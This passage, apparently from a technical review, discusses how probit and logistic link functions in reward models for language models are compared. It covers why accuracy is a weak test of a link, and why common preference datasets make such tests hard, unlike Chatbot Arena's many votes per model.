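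There are very few tests of different links on the same human labels for language-model replies. The closest is Siththaranjan and colleagues' comparison of the normal and logistic models, which predicted 68.4% and 68.2% of helpfulness labels correctly. The normal model also had a separate standard deviation for every reply, so the link was not the only difference. Accuracy is also a poor test of a link, because it depends only on which reply scores higher, and every symmetric link favours that reply. The loss on unseen labels would be more informative, but these studies mostly report accuracy or the quality of the chosen replies. Their results on trained policies come from simulated labels.

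Researchers who use the probit link for language models still choose it for convenience. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which presents a method for matching users with language models they might like, uses the probit link because it works well with Gaussian processes and gives good estimates of uncertainty.

The usual datasets for training reward models are also badly suited to testing the link. Each reply typically appears in only one comparison, so researchers can't check whether the score difference between A and C equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. They can do this for the language models in Chatbot Arena, which had more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models when Sun and colleagues described it, an average of over 26,000 per model. With the usual datasets, a neural network has to infer the scores from similarities between texts, and if its predictions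 are poor, the cause may be the link or the network.
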